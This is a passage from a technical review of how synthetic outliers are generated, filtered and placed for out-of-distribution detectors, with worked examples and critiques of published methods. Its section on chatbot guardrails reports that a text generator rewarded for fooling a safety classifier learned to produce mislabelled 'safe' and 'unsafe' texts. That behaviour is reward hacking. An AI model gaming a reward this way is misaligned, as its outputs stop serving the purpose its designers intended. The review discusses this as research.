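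A hypothetical example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose every ID input has a reconstruction error of exactly 0 and the outliers' errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so all the outliers are correctly labelled. If each triangular bump extends 0.5 to either side, the estimated ID density exceeds the outlier density for every error below 0.25. A quarter of the outliers then get a weight of 0, and another quarter lose part of their weight. If the bumps extend 0.05 to either side, fewer than 5% of the outliers get a weight of 0. Random step lengths probably make the problem worse, because short steps produce many outliers with small errors.

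This diagnosis fits the figures. Precision fell from 0.174 to 0.123, as expected if the detector had lost the outliers closest to the boundary. AUROC barely changed, so the detector still ranked inputs well but had become overconfident.

The weights could not have helped with uniform outliers on the haystack. If the sampling method gave every outlier the correct constant value, they were all actually ID, and removing them would have left no outliers to train on. If the outliers had other values, their labels were correct and there was no conflict to remove.

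The weights also take time to calculate. With uniform outliers, fitting the detector took 334 seconds instead of 48 on the line and 696 instead of 119 on the circle. Scoring new inputs slowed too, from 2 seconds to 29 on the line. Only training uses the weights, so a better implementation could probably avoid the slower scoring.

### The test on aerosol trajectories

In the 2026 version, Krumbiegel and colleagues add a test on data from SOSAA, a model that simulates atmospheric chemistry in a column of air. The simulations follow parcels of air to a measurement station in Hyytiälä, Finland, as Tyree's thesis describes.

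The test compares two detectors. One is an auto-encoder trained on ID data alone, which uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual its reconstruction errors are. The other also trains on synthetic outliers, weighted with the formula. Krumbiegel and colleagues examined the confidence of both on seven groups of inputs. Some groups, such as samples from a normal distribution fitted to the training data, had no certain label, so Krumbiegel and colleagues calculated scores from only two groups, held-out ID data and random inputs whose features are independent of each other. The random inputs are certain to be OOD because the features of real trajectories depend on each other.

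The auto-encoder separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1, but it was underconfident even on inputs that were clearly ID. Training with weighted outliers made its calibration almost perfect but slightly lowered its AUROC. Most inputs then had a confidence close to 0 or 1. Krumbiegel and colleagues consider underconfidence safer than overconfidence, which leads people to trust wrong results, but they still count the better calibration as a clear improvement.

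The comparison can't show that the weights caused the improvement in calibration, because the auto-encoder alone used no synthetic outliers, while the other detector used weighted ones. Unweighted outliers might have improved calibration just as much, or more.

A classifier trained on any reasonable outliers would probably be better calibrated than the auto-encoder, with or without weights, because it estimates a probability, whereas the auto-encoder's confidence may be a percentile. In the toy problems, Krumbiegel and colleagues convert an unsupervised detector's score into a confidence by finding its percentile among the scores of held-out ID samples. A new ID input is then as likely to get a confidence of 0.1 as 0.9, and the average over ID inputs is 0.5 however good the detector is. If they used the same conversion for the aerosol data, the auto-encoder was bound to be underconfident.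 Suppose 1,000 OOD inputs have confidences close to 0 and 1,000 ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every input with a confidence of about 0.55 is ID, so calibration is poor, yet AUROC is close to 1. The auto-encoder's results match this pattern.

The test also provides little evidence about the boundary, where label conflicts matter most. Inputs with independent features are easy to reject, so the auto-encoder already had a nearly perfect AUROC. The slight decrease fits the expectation that weights create ties among ID-like inputs, but many other differences between the two detectors could have caused it. A third detector, trained on the same outliers without weights, would isolate the effect of the weights. Testing on OOD inputs close to real trajectories would show whether the weights make the boundary too loose.

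### Why train a classifier if the densities are known?

The formula requires estimates of both densities. Anyone who has them can calculate the ratio p(x)/q(x) for any input and threshold it without training a classifier.

With r = 1 and correct densities, the ideal weighted confidence is p(x)/q(x) where p(x) is smaller than q(x), and 1 elsewhere. This equals 1 − w(x), so the best possible classifier learns a value that the engineer had already calculated before training.

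One reply is that a rough estimate can be good enough for the weights. The classifier also trains on the real samples and the outliers, which carry information about the true densities, so it can correct some of the estimate's errors. To see how much, suppose the engineer fits a normal distribution to the data in the one-feature example but gets the standard deviation wrong. The table compares a detector that uses 1 − w(x) as its confidence with an ideal classifier trained with outliers weighted by w(x). Both use r = 1 and no rescaling.

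| Estimated standard deviation (true value 1) | Estimate alone: boundary | Estimate alone: ID data rejected | Weighted classifier: boundary | Weighted classifier: ID data rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | ±1.54 | 12.3% | ±1.80 | 7.2% |
| 1 | ±2.04 | 4.2% | ±2.04 | 4.2% |
| 1.5 | ±2.74 | 0.6% | ±2.37 | 1.8% |

Whether the estimate is too narrow or too wide, the weighted classifier corrects about half of the error in the boundary. An unweighted classifier rejects 9.6% of ID data. If the estimate is too narrow, the detector based on the estimate alone does worse than the unweighted classifier, but the weighted classifier does better. If the estimate is too wide, the detector based on the estimate alone accepts 55% of the uniform outliers, and the weighted classifier accepts 47%.

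This correction works only where some outliers keep a nonzero weight. With an estimated standard deviation of 1.5, every outlier within ±2.10 has a weight of 0, so the classifier learns only from ID samples in that range. The haystack result suggests that this problem can get much worse when the data have a sharp edge.

An engineer can also obtain the ratio without estimating either density. Physicists often do this when a simulation can produce samples but nobody can write down their probability. In a tutorial for ROOT, a data-analysis program from CERN, Syring estimates a likelihood ratio by training a neural network to tell samples of a normal distribution from samples of a uniform one, which is the same task as in the one-feature example. An engineer could train an unweighted detector, convert its confidence into an estimate of p(x)/q(x), calculate the weights from that and train again.

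But the second round of training then seems unnecessary, at least for an ideal classifier. The weighted boundary lies where p(x) = q(x) · r/(1 + r), and the unweighted detector's confidence there is 1/(2 + r). With one outlier per ID sample, lowering its threshold from 1/2 to 1/3 moves the boundary from ±1.66 to ±2.04, where the weights would put it. With ten outliers per sample, the equivalent threshold is 1/12. If the engineer needs well-scaled confidences and not just decisions, the estimated ratio, capped at 1, gives the same values as weighting with r = 1.

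Unlike a new threshold, weighting can make the training data cleaner. The pump detector that copies the nearest training label rejects about 16% of normal readings, and no threshold can fix this because its confidence is always 0 or 1. Weighting removes the outliers in the band, so the detector accepts every normal reading away from the edges. A majority vote among the 15 nearest points rejects only about 1 in 1,000 normal readings there even without weights, so weighting barely improves its accuracy. Weighting is therefore most promising for flexible classifiers that tend to memorise individual labels. It should be compared with an unweighted detector whose threshold accepts the same share of held-out ID readings.

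## Can conflicting outliers be removed or relabelled before training?

Weighting keeps every synthetic outlier but reduces the influence of some. An engineer can instead check the outliers after generating them and discard or relabel those that look normal. Any classifier can then train on the cleaned set without a special loss. Discarded outliers are easy to replace because the generator can produce more. The main difficulty is deciding which outliers to discard when the boundary of normal operation is unknown.

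### The distance filter

The simplest rule keeps a candidate only if the nearest real input is at least a distance ε away. Steinbuss and Böhm describe an algorithm by Neugebauer and colleagues that builds this rule into the generator:

1. Add normally distributed noise to each real input.
2. Measure the distance from the result to the closest real input, and keep the result as an outlier if that distance is at least ε.
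3. Pick one of the outliers kept so far at random, add noise to it and test the new point in the same way.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are enough outliers.

Step 3 starts from accepted outliers, so it can fill the space beyond the data, but the outliers can also drift outwards because the rule sets a minimum distance and no maximum. The real inputs must all be normal. If they include a fault, the filter removes the outliers around it, and the detector gets no examples that would teach it to reject such faults.

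The table applies the rule to the pump's 1,000 uniform outliers, with 1,000 real readings spread evenly over the band. The counts are approximate averages.

| ε | Mislabelled outliers left (of 190) | Correct outliers left within 0.5 units of the band (of 122) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 127 | 121 |
| 0.1 | 39 | 115 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

An ε of 0.2 works well here because it removes nearly all the conflicts and keeps three quarters of the useful outliers near the band. Raising ε further removes only correctly labelled outliers. For example, a slipping belt that shifts the current 2.5 units from its normal value produces a reading 1.06 units from the band, so an ε of 1.5 would discard every outlier that resembles this fault.

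When data are scarce, the filter has to remove more correct outliers to be as effective. With 100 readings instead of 1,000, the gaps between readings are about three times as wide, and an ε of 0.2 leaves roughly half the mislabelled outliers in place. Clearing the band about as thoroughly as with 1,000 readings requires an ε of 0.63, which also removes three quarters of the correct outliers within 0.5 units of the band.

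The rule also disqualifies a candidate if even one real input is nearby, however rare such inputs are. In the one-feature example with one outlier per ID sample, an ε of 0.1 moves the ideal boundary from ±1.66 to about ±2.68 if there are 1,000 real samples. With 100,000 samples, the boundary moves to about ±3.80, and the detector accepts 76% of the uniform outliers. The graded weight from the previous section falls gradually as ID data become denser, and with accurate density estimates it puts the boundary at ±2.04 whatever the sample size.

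### Negative selection

Negative selection is inspired by the immune system, in which T cells distinguish the body's own cells from foreign ones. The basic algorithm generates random candidates, discards those that match normal data and uses the rest as detectors. It works only on binary data. Steinbuss and Böhm describe a version by Gonzalez and colleagues for real-valued data, in which each candidate is the centre of a sphere of radius r (here a distance, not the number of outliers per ID sample).

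The algorithm finds each candidate's nearest real inputs and takes the median of their distances to it. If the median is below r, the algorithm moves the candidate away from those inputs. If a candidate stays too close for too many rounds, the algorithm replaces it with a new random one. If the median is at least r, the algorithm moves the candidate away from the other candidates, so that together they cover the empty space. The final candidates serve as synthetic outliers.

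Moving a conflicting outlier can turn it into a useful one near the boundary, whereas the distance filter would only discard it. The median makes the algorithm less sensitive to a single misplaced reading, but it also leaves rare in-distribution inputs unprotected. If the pump has only one recorded reading from an unusual operating mode, a candidate right beside that reading passes the test as long as the candidate's other neighbours are far away.

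Steinbuss and Böhm tested neither method in their comparison of generators. They left out the distance filter because its inventors had proposed it for data with very few features, and negative selection because their implementation took far too long to run. Their results do give a reason not to filter too strictly, since the best generator drew outliers from a distribution fitted to the real data, and filtering with a large ε would discard many of them.

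### Using a classifier as the filter

Fan and colleagues' filter, also in the survey, trains a classifier to separate real inputs from artificial ones. It replaces every outlier classified as real with a new one, then trains again, and stops when a round replaces very few. In the pump example, 190 of the 1,000 outliers fall in the band, and an ideal classifier removes them all. About 36 of their replacements fall in the band, then about 7 in the next round and 1 in the round after that, so the conflict disappears after a few rounds.

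With 6,000 outliers, the conflict is too severe for the same filter to work. The ideal confidence in the band is then 0.47, so the classifier labels none of the outliers as real and the process stops after the first round. The filter also fails if the classifier memorises its training labels, because it then recognises every outlier as artificial. The engineer can avoid both problems by giving the two classes equal total weight while filtering, and by judging each outlier with a classifier that didn't train on it.

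Even when this filter works, it may not move the boundary. In the one-feature example with r = 1, it removes the outliers within ±1.66. This raises confidence there to 1, but the detector still rejects 9.6% of ID data.

Some filters select informative outliers instead of correctly labelled ones, which can make label conflicts worse. Abe and colleagues train several classifiers in turn and favour candidates on which they disagree. Classifiers often disagree near a boundary, but also where real data and outliers overlap and the labels are a random mixture. By the survey's formula, a filter with ten classifiers keeps a candidate with a probability of 0.0008 if all ten classify it as an outlier with full confidence, 0.5 if they are evenly split, and almost 1 if all ten classify it as normal with full confidence.

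### Filtering sentences by meaning

For text, a filter should compare the intents behind sentences, because two sentences can share most of their words and mean different things. *OodGAN* (Marek, Auvray and colleagues, 2021) generates outliers for voice assistants, which have to recognise requests they can't fulfil. Its generator gets one reward for sentences that a discriminator classifies as real requests, and another for sentences that an intent classifier can't assign to any of the assistant's functions.

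Some of the generated sentences still had nearly the same meaning as a real request, and Marek and colleagues found that these confused the detector. Other sentences appeared repeatedly. They used an automatic filter to remove the repeats and the sentences that were identical or similar to in-distribution examples, but don't explain how the filter measures similarity.

In one of the paper's datasets, the assistant handles alarms, reminders and the weather. With the generated outliers, the share of valid requests wrongly flagged as OOD, when the detector caught 95% of OOD requests, fell from 8.10% to 2.59%. On a harder dataset with 150 intents, it fell only from 28.11% to 26.07%. Without a run on unfiltered sentences, we can't tell how much the filter contributed. Conflicts may also have remained, because the generated outliers listed in the paper include "Remind me of my 4pm and Game of Thrones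 alarm", which an assistant for alarms and reminders should probably accept.

Marek and colleagues also rebuilt an earlier generator, published in 2020 by Zheng, Chen and Huang, and got much worse results than its inventors had reported. On the dataset with 150 intents, their AUROC was 88.79%, below both the reported 95.4% and the 90.89% of a classifier trained without outliers.

Two of the inventors, Zheng and Chen (2022), replied in *Accuracy on In-Domain Samples Matters When Building Out-of-Domain detectors*. They mainly suspect a weak intent classifier, because the rebuilt version recognised 88% of valid requests correctly, while a simple network can exceed 93%. They also suspect label conflict, because too many of the generated outliers may have carried ID intents, a problem they had met in their own early experiments.

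Marek and colleagues first trained the intent classifier that steers the generator, then froze it. Zheng and Chen argue that such a classifier is too strong at the start to guide the generator, which may learn to ignore it and produce ordinary requests. They instead trained the classifier and generator together from scratch, and found that carefully filtering the output also helped.

Zheng and Chen didn't have Marek and colleagues' code, so their explanations are informed guesses. Marek and colleagues had a different explanation, that the component which turns internal codes back into sentences reproduced only 0.37% of the words correctly. If so, most of the outliers were probably gibberish, which seldom carries a valid intent. The classifier may also matter more than the generator. Zheng and Chen report an AUROC of 92.86% for a simple classifier trained without any outliers, above the 91.24%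 that Marek and colleagues got with OodGAN.

### Outliers written by language models

Language models can write fluent outliers on request, but it is easier to check that a text is fluent than that its OOD label is correct. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 to write OOD texts for detectors of toxic and harmful content. They removed invalid entries, texts that were too long or too short, and low-quality or repetitive ones. None of these filters tests whether a text is OOD.

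This did no visible harm when the OOD texts were maths or programming problems, which are easy to tell apart from online comments. In one harder pair, the ID and OOD texts were different categories of harm from the same collection. Accuracy on the ID task fell from 83.54% without outliers to 68.91% with synthetic ones, which Abbas and colleagues attribute to the similarity in meaning. Wrong labels can explain only part of the drop, because training on real OOD texts also lowered accuracy, to 73.52%. The remaining 4.6 points could come from mislabelled synthetic texts or from other differences between the synthetic and real texts.

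*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) creates outliers without text, by taking a weighted average of the internal representations of two requests with different intents. It labels every mixture OOD and describes no check on the result. The mixing proportion is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so one request makes up at least 95% of the mixture in a tenth of cases. These mixtures are nearly copies of a valid request, and excluding extreme proportions would avoid them.

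*How DDAIR you?* (2026) tests meaning more directly. It addresses a problem with using a language model to write extra training examples for known intents: a sentence may fit another intent better than the requested one. For each intent, the method averages the embeddings (lists of numbers meant to represent meaning) of a few example sentences. It flags a new sentence if the nearest average belongs to the wrong intent. This works because each known intent has examples. "Everything else" has no useful average, so an engineer who adapts the test to outliers has to use the distance filter again, measuring ε between embeddings and flagging sentences that lie too close to any known intent.

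A similar problem arises with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" in guardrails, the classifiers that screen requests to a chatbot or its answers. Their designers want safe texts that look dangerous, so that the classifier doesn't just react to alarming words. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) generates risky texts in pairs with harmless ones that share their surface features, and ends with a verification stage. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) uses 6,400 difficult examples from GPT-4, including 2,500 safe documents that look dangerous. It checks generated documents against its category scheme and removes duplicates of real documents, but a document can pass both checks and still have the wrong label.

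Independent judges can check whether a text's label is correct. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) has three language models label each generated text and keeps the text only if at least two agree with the intended label. The paper uses this rule to build a test set, but it would also work for training data. If each model wrongly approves 10% of mislabelled texts and their errors are independent, 2.8% of the mislabelled texts pass, but if all three make the same mistakes, 10% pass.

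In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) treat every generated label as provisional. Besides comparing embeddings and using a language model as a judge, they look for examples whose loss stays high during training. They add a term to the objective that spreads the losses out, so that suspicious examples form a separate group they can remove. Cleaning the training data this way raised F1 on all four test sets, for example from 0.49 to 0.59 on one set of chatbot requests, but a measure that covers all thresholds fell slightly on two of them.

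An example can have high loss because it is mislabelled or because it is difficult. Ilin and colleagues rewarded a text generator for examples that their classifier got wrong, and it soon learned to write unsafe texts for the label "safe" and safe texts for the label "unsafe". When they selected difficult examples for training, they first dropped the 20% with the highest loss as likely errors, a share they chose by rule of thumb. If fewer than 20% are mislabelled, this rule discards correctly labelled examples, much as a large ε does.

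### Restoring the original image

Ilyas and colleagues had an advantage over most people who filter outliers, because they knew what each edited region had originally shown. Their method, SynOE-OD, gives each edited region to Grounding DINO, the detector that recognises objects by name, together with the names of the intended and the original object, such as "penguin" and "car". The next step depends on the answer:

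- If the answer is "penguin", the region keeps its OOD label and gets a tighter box.
- If the answer is "car", the method restores the original pixels and the original label.
- If Grounding DINO finds neither, the method deletes the box, so the region has no label.

The team tried to replace 9,952 cars, but 13% of the replacements were still cars. Restoring the originals in those cases produced the 3.7-point gain reported earlier. Restoring is safer than relabelling the generated car, because the training set regains a real photograph with a label that people had already assigned. It is also better than deleting, which would lose a real example each time.

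In object detection, deleting a label can create a conflict, because training treats unlabelled objects as background. When the team left 2,741 synthetic outliers in the images without labels, average precision on unusual objects in the RoadAnomaly test set fell from 26.0% to 20.0% with one detector and from 29.3% to 20.1% with another. If Grounding DINO misses a penguin and the method deletes its box, the detector learns to treat that penguin as background. A filter for whole images or pump readings avoids this problem because it can discard the entire example.

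A uniformly sampled outlier was never a real reading, so the pump's engineer has no original reading to restore. Relabelling the outlier as normal would be riskier than discarding it, because relabelling a correctly labelled outlier teaches the detector to accept a fault, while discarding it only removes one training example.

### How filters fail

A filter has the same weaknesses as the features or model it uses. Suppose the bank from an earlier example filters questions with embeddings that mostly reflect shared words. "How do I cancel my flight?" then lies close to "How do I cancel my account?", so the filter removes a useful outlier. "I'm done with you, shut everything down" shares almost no words with the real question, so it stays in the training set as an outlier even though the customer wants the same thing. A detector that uses the same embeddings is also weak on the sentences the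 filter gets wrong.

A separate model helps, as Grounding DINO did for the street scenes, but it can only check for the classes in its prompt. If the image generator turns a car into a truck, a prompt with only "penguin" and "car" doesn't include the right class, although a truck is also an ID object. Adding all ID classes to the prompt would help with such cases. A manual review like the one by Ilyas and colleagues is a sensible precaution with any automatic filter, because the filter's mistakes would otherwise go unnoticed.

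Filters that compare candidates with the training sample can't protect normal inputs missing from that sample, such as the pump's cold starts. Outliers in the cold-start region pass the distance test, and filtering can increase their number. Suppose cold starts cover 4% of the square, all outside the band. Of 1,000 uniform outliers, about 40 land in that region. If the engineer discards every outlier in the band and draws replacements until there are 1,000 again, about 49 land there.

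A filter with outside knowledge can recognise some normal inputs that are missing from the real data. A language model may recognise an unusual way of asking to close an account even if the bank has no record of it, and an object detector may recognise a car model that appears in none of the street photographs. Both depend on normal inputs having a name or description that the model has already learned. Sensor readings usually have neither, so an engineer monitoring a pump would have to ask someone who has watched it start in winter which readings are normal.

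## How close to the boundary should synthetic outliers be placed?

Filters clean up outliers after a generator has made them, but an engineer can also control how far from the in-distribution data the generator places them. Suppose the pump's engineer puts outliers in two strips, one on each side of the band and each half a unit wide, with as many outliers as normal readings. The table shows the ideal detector as the strips move inwards, assuming that its boundary lies in the middle of any gap between the strips and the band.

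| Gap between band and strips | Boundary: largest accepted difference between speed and current | Normal readings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.00 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.90 | 10% |
| −0.3 | 0.70 | 30% |

With a gap of two units, the detector accepts a fault that puts the current 1.9 units off. Moving the strips closer tightens the boundary, but if they enter the band, the detector starts rejecting normal readings. Placing a strip 0.1 units too far out loosens the boundary by only 0.05 units, whereas placing it 0.1 units too far in makes the detector reject a tenth of normal operation. An engineer who is unsure where the band ends should therefore place outliers slightly too far out, unless missed faults are much worse than false alarms.

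Real data don't come with a marked edge, so each method needs a rule for estimating where to stop.

### Letting the detector's confidence set the step

Krumbiegel and colleagues introduce a rule called t-poking and apply it to the fast gradient sign method, which moves ID-like points away from the data by a step of length t. After every batch, epoch or training run, the rule checks a condition, for example that the mean confidence on ID inputs is at least 0.95. It multiplies t by a back-off factor if the check fails and by a poking factor if it succeeds. Low confidence on ID inputs suggests that the outliers are too close, so the back-off factor has to be above 1 and the poking factor below 1.

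For the pump, let each outlier be a normal reading whose current moves t units away from the band's centre line, with one outlier per reading. If readings fill the band evenly and t is below 1, a share 1 − t of the outliers stays in the band. The ideal confidence is 0.5 where outliers and readings overlap and 1 in the rest of the band, so the mean is (1 + t)/2. Here are six checks with a poking factor of 0.7 and a back-off factor of 1.2, both invented:

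| Check | t | Mean ID confidence | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | shrink |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.00 | shrink |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.99 | shrink |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.84 | enlarge |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.91 | enlarge |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | shrink |

With fixed factors, t would keep swinging between about 0.7 and 1. Krumbiegel and colleagues therefore adjust the factor gradually so that t converges. In this example, t settles near 0.9, where the mean confidence is 0.95. A tenth of the outliers are then in the band, and the readings among them get a confidence of only 0.5. A target mean confidence of 0.99 would reduce the share of mislabelled outliers to 2%.

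The rule depends on the detector's confidence, which is affected by more than the labels. If the engineer measures confidence on the training readings, a detector that memorises them passes every check and t shrinks towards zero, so the check needs held-out readings. If the network is too simple, its poor fit lowers confidence and t grows instead. On the circle problem, the network's average ID confidence was only about 0.85 even with uniform outliers, few of which conflicted with ID data, so a target of 0.95 could push the outliers outwards.

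In the 2025 version of the *phepy* paper, Tyree and colleagues compared t-poking with random step lengths between 0 and 1. The scores are F1 scores computed from summed confidences, as before.

| Problem | Random step lengths | t-poking |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.830 | 0.935 |
| Circle | 0.512 | 0.555 |
| Haystack | 0.297 | 0.448 |

Only the step lengths differ between the columns, so this is a fairly clean test of distance. The gains are also larger than any that weighting achieved on these problems. However, the reference detector again supplied ideal directions for the steps. With directions from a learned model, a longer step may land in another part of the ID data instead of outside it. The results have no error ranges.

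### Keeping the least likely candidates

VOS fits a normal distribution to each class separately and samples outliers from the tails, so an outlier that is unlikely for a cat may be a typical dog. *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues, 2023) instead fits one density to all the classes together. It uses a normalizing flow, a network that converts features into normally distributed numbers. Running the network in reverse generates new features, and running it forward gives the exact density that the model assigns to each one.

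In each training iteration, the method draws k candidates from the flow and keeps the s least likely as outliers. Together, k and s control how close the outliers are to the boundary. If the flow matches the ID data exactly, about s/(k + 1) of the ID data is less likely than the most likely outlier kept. The table applies this to the one-feature example with standard normal data.

| Candidates k | Kept s | ID data less likely than the most typical outlier kept | Its position |
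|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9% | ±1.69 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% | ±2.81 |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | ±1.65 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | ±3.89 |

Kumar and colleagues varied k and s on PASCAL-VOC, a dataset of street-level and everyday photographs with 20 object classes. With s = 1, detection improved as k grew, then peaked and declined. They attribute the decline to outliers too far out to inform the detector about the boundary. With k = 200, keeping more outliers made detection worse, because some of them lay well inside the ID data. The first experiment varies distance while keeping the generator and the number of outliers fixed, but the second also changes how many outliers the detector sees.

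They also tried to place outliers exactly at the boundary, which they defined by the likelihood of the least likely real feature. This version moves samples towards lower likelihood until their average log-likelihood reaches that level. The results below use a step size of 0.5 and objects from MS-COCO as the OOD test data.

| Outliers s | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.13% | 86.73% |
| 2 | 49.48% | 87.95% |
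| 4 | 47.23% | 89.44% |
| 8 | 48.28% | 89.61% |
| 16 | 59.60% | 82.09% |
| 64 | 58.67% | 82.22% |

The sharp decline between 8 and 16 probably occurs because the rule tests only the average log-likelihood of a group of outliers, an explanation Kumar and colleagues also give. If the boundary is at a log-likelihood of −100, two outliers at −50 and −150 satisfy the rule, even though one is well inside the ID data and the other far outside. A larger group has more room for such a spread. Testing each outlier separately would avoid this problem, but the limit would still depend on a single unusual training feature.

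Even the best of these settings did worse than choosing the least likely candidates, which reached an FPR95 of 44.15% and an AUROC of 89.71%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that outliers confined to the boundary don't represent the space beyond it. This agrees with the earlier finding by Hendrycks and colleagues that a training set probably needs some easy outliers.

Another comparison uses VOS+, a modified VOS that keeps the normal distributions but rejects any outlier that is more likely under another class than under its own. This helps separate the effect of how outliers are selected from the effect of how they are generated.

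| Method | FPR95, MS-COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 48.22% | 52.74% | 2.43 hours |
| VOS+ | 45.59% | 47.96% | 7.38 hours |
| Flow | 44.15% | 45.08% | 2.18 hours |

Rejecting those outliers accounts for almost two thirds of the flow's advantage on both test sets. That would be good evidence that conflicts with other classes were hurting VOS, but the baseline is uncertain. The paper's main comparison uses VOS's own published results, 47.77% and 48.33%. VOS+ improves on the published OpenImages score by only 0.4 points.

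### Crossing from one class to another

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, place outliers relative to the boundary between two ID classes. They train an image encoder whose features an image generator can turn back into pictures. For each training image, they move the features in small steps that increase the classifier's error and count the steps until the predicted class changes. They keep the 5% of features that need the fewest steps, push them across the class boundary and then take c further steps. A diffusion model turns the results into 100,000 outlier images.

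Liao and colleagues tested values of c from 0 to 5 and got the best results with 2. They suggest that a small c leaves features too close to the in-distribution (ID) data, while a large c may move them into another ID region. In their illustrations, the images gradually turn into another class or leave the distribution.

A change of predicted class doesn't guarantee that a feature has left the ID data. The classifier assigns every point to some class, so its boundaries run through empty space and through places where classes meet. Take two equally common classes whose single feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If their means are six standard deviations apart, the ID density at the class boundary is about 2% of the density at either mean. If the means are only two standard deviations apart, the density is highest at the boundary, so an outlier there conflicts with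 the most common ID inputs. Moving the outlier further toward the other class doesn't help either. In the well-separated case, the ID density one standard deviation past the boundary is already six times the density at the boundary.

The method also starts from the images closest to a class boundary, where two classes are most likely to overlap. In a high-dimensional space, the steps may lead away from both classes, and the rule includes no check for this. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may also be wrong about unfamiliar features, and so about whether they have crossed the boundary.

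Their experiments with CIFAR-100 as ID data nevertheless show how much the movement matters. The scores are averages over five OOD datasets.

| Features turned into outlier images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Close to a class boundary, not moved | 99.61% | 7.83% |
| Chosen at random, moved across | 44.26% | 89.79% |
| Moved away from class centres | 40.51% | 91.63% |
| Moved by random noise | 18.99% | 95.04% |
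| Close to a class boundary, moved across (BOOD) | 10.67% | 97.42% |

An AUROC of 7.83% is far worse than guessing. When an OOD input was paired with a real ID input, the detector gave the OOD input the higher ID score 92% of the time. Without the steps, the outliers are images generated from ID features, so nearly all of their labels are probably wrong. The detector learned to reject inputs that look like ID data, and the test outliers, such as textures and house numbers, look less like ID data than the real ID inputs do. BOOD starts from the same kind of features and uses the same image generator, so the difference comes from moving the features.

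It is less clear that crossing a class boundary is the best way to move features. DreamOOD, an earlier method that generates images from low-likelihood features, had an FPR95 of 40.31%. Moving features with random noise alone achieves nearly three quarters of BOOD's improvement over DreamOOD. Random noise and BOOD may move features different distances, so the comparison doesn't show whether BOOD's remaining advantage comes from direction or distance.

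The improvement is much smaller on other data. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID data, FPR95 fell from DreamOOD's 38.76% to 35.37%. On two harder test sets, with OOD images closer to those classes, average FPR95 fell less, from 67.19% to 64.93%. One would expect a larger gain on these sets if outliers near the boundary mainly helped with difficult cases.

### A shell with an inner and an outer limit

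Karzanov and Detyniecki limit the distance on both sides, with a procedure borrowed from conformal prediction. Conformal prediction compares a new input's strangeness score with the scores of held-out calibration samples. If the new input comes from the same distribution as those samples, it has about a 5% chance of scoring above their 95th percentile, whatever the shape of the distribution. The method, Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis (GCOS), uses such percentiles as follows:

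1. Find the directions in which each class's features vary least. By default, these are the directions left over once the others explain 90% of the variance.
2. Start at the class mean and move along one of these directions, or along their average.
3. Search for the two distances at which the Mahalanobis score reaches the 95th and 99th percentiles of the calibration scores.
4. Place the outlier at a random distance between them.

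The method recalculates the percentiles at the start of every epoch, so the shell follows the features as the network learns. Karzanov and Detyniecki don't claim a statistical guarantee for this step, because the calibration samples influence training and so are no longer comparable with new inputs. Even a guarantee would only limit how many ID inputs fall in the shell. It would not show that a synthetic point there is OOD.

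An outlier can also score between the two percentiles without being close to ID data. The Mahalanobis score adds up deviations over all features, and an ID input usually deviates a little in each. A GCOS outlier reaches the same total by deviating in a single direction. The table shows where the shell lies along that direction if the features are independent and normally distributed.

| Features | Shell, in standard deviations from the class mean | ID values beyond its inner edge in that direction |
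|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 to 2.58 | 5% |
| 2 | 2.45 to 3.03 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 4.28 to 4.82 | 0.002% |
| 128 | 12.5 to 13.0 | practically none |

The network in the main experiments has 128 features. If they all varied independently, GCOS outliers would hardly conflict with ID data, but they would be easy to tell apart from it. Features of a trained network usually vary in fewer directions, so the real shell is probably closer to the ID data than in the last row.

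The percentiles need enough calibration samples as well. For Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits, Karzanov and Detyniecki report roughly 600 calibration images per class, a tenth of the training data. The same share of their dog photographs would be about 14 per breed. The 95th and 99th percentiles of 14 scores are both close to the highest score, and 14 images are too few to estimate how 128 features vary. When they used conformal p-values for the final decision in another experiment, two of the three training variants had an AUROC of 50% on the dogs, which is chance level, and the third had 2.4%. With 14 samples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/15, or 0.067, so a test at the 5% level can't reject anything.

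The main experiments use OOD inputs similar to the ID data: digits in the wrong colours, unfamiliar dog breeds, defective industrial parts (MVTec) and eye diseases absent from the training set. The table gives AUROC in percent and includes NCIS, which generates outlier images with a diffusion model.

| Dataset | VOS | NCIS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 94.71 | 96.72 | 99.50 | 92.90 |
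| Dogs | 99.25 | 99.35 | 99.55 | 97.39 |
| MVTec | 80.37 | 96.50 | 95.61 | 98.71 |
| Eye diseases | 70.52 | 75.29 | 79.23 | 76.60 |
| Average | 86.21 | 91.97 | 93.47 | 91.40 |

GCOS has the best average in the main results, but its average over five runs is 2.1 points lower, slightly below that of NCIS. Which of the two ranks higher could therefore depend on the run, although GCOS stays well ahead of VOS on average.

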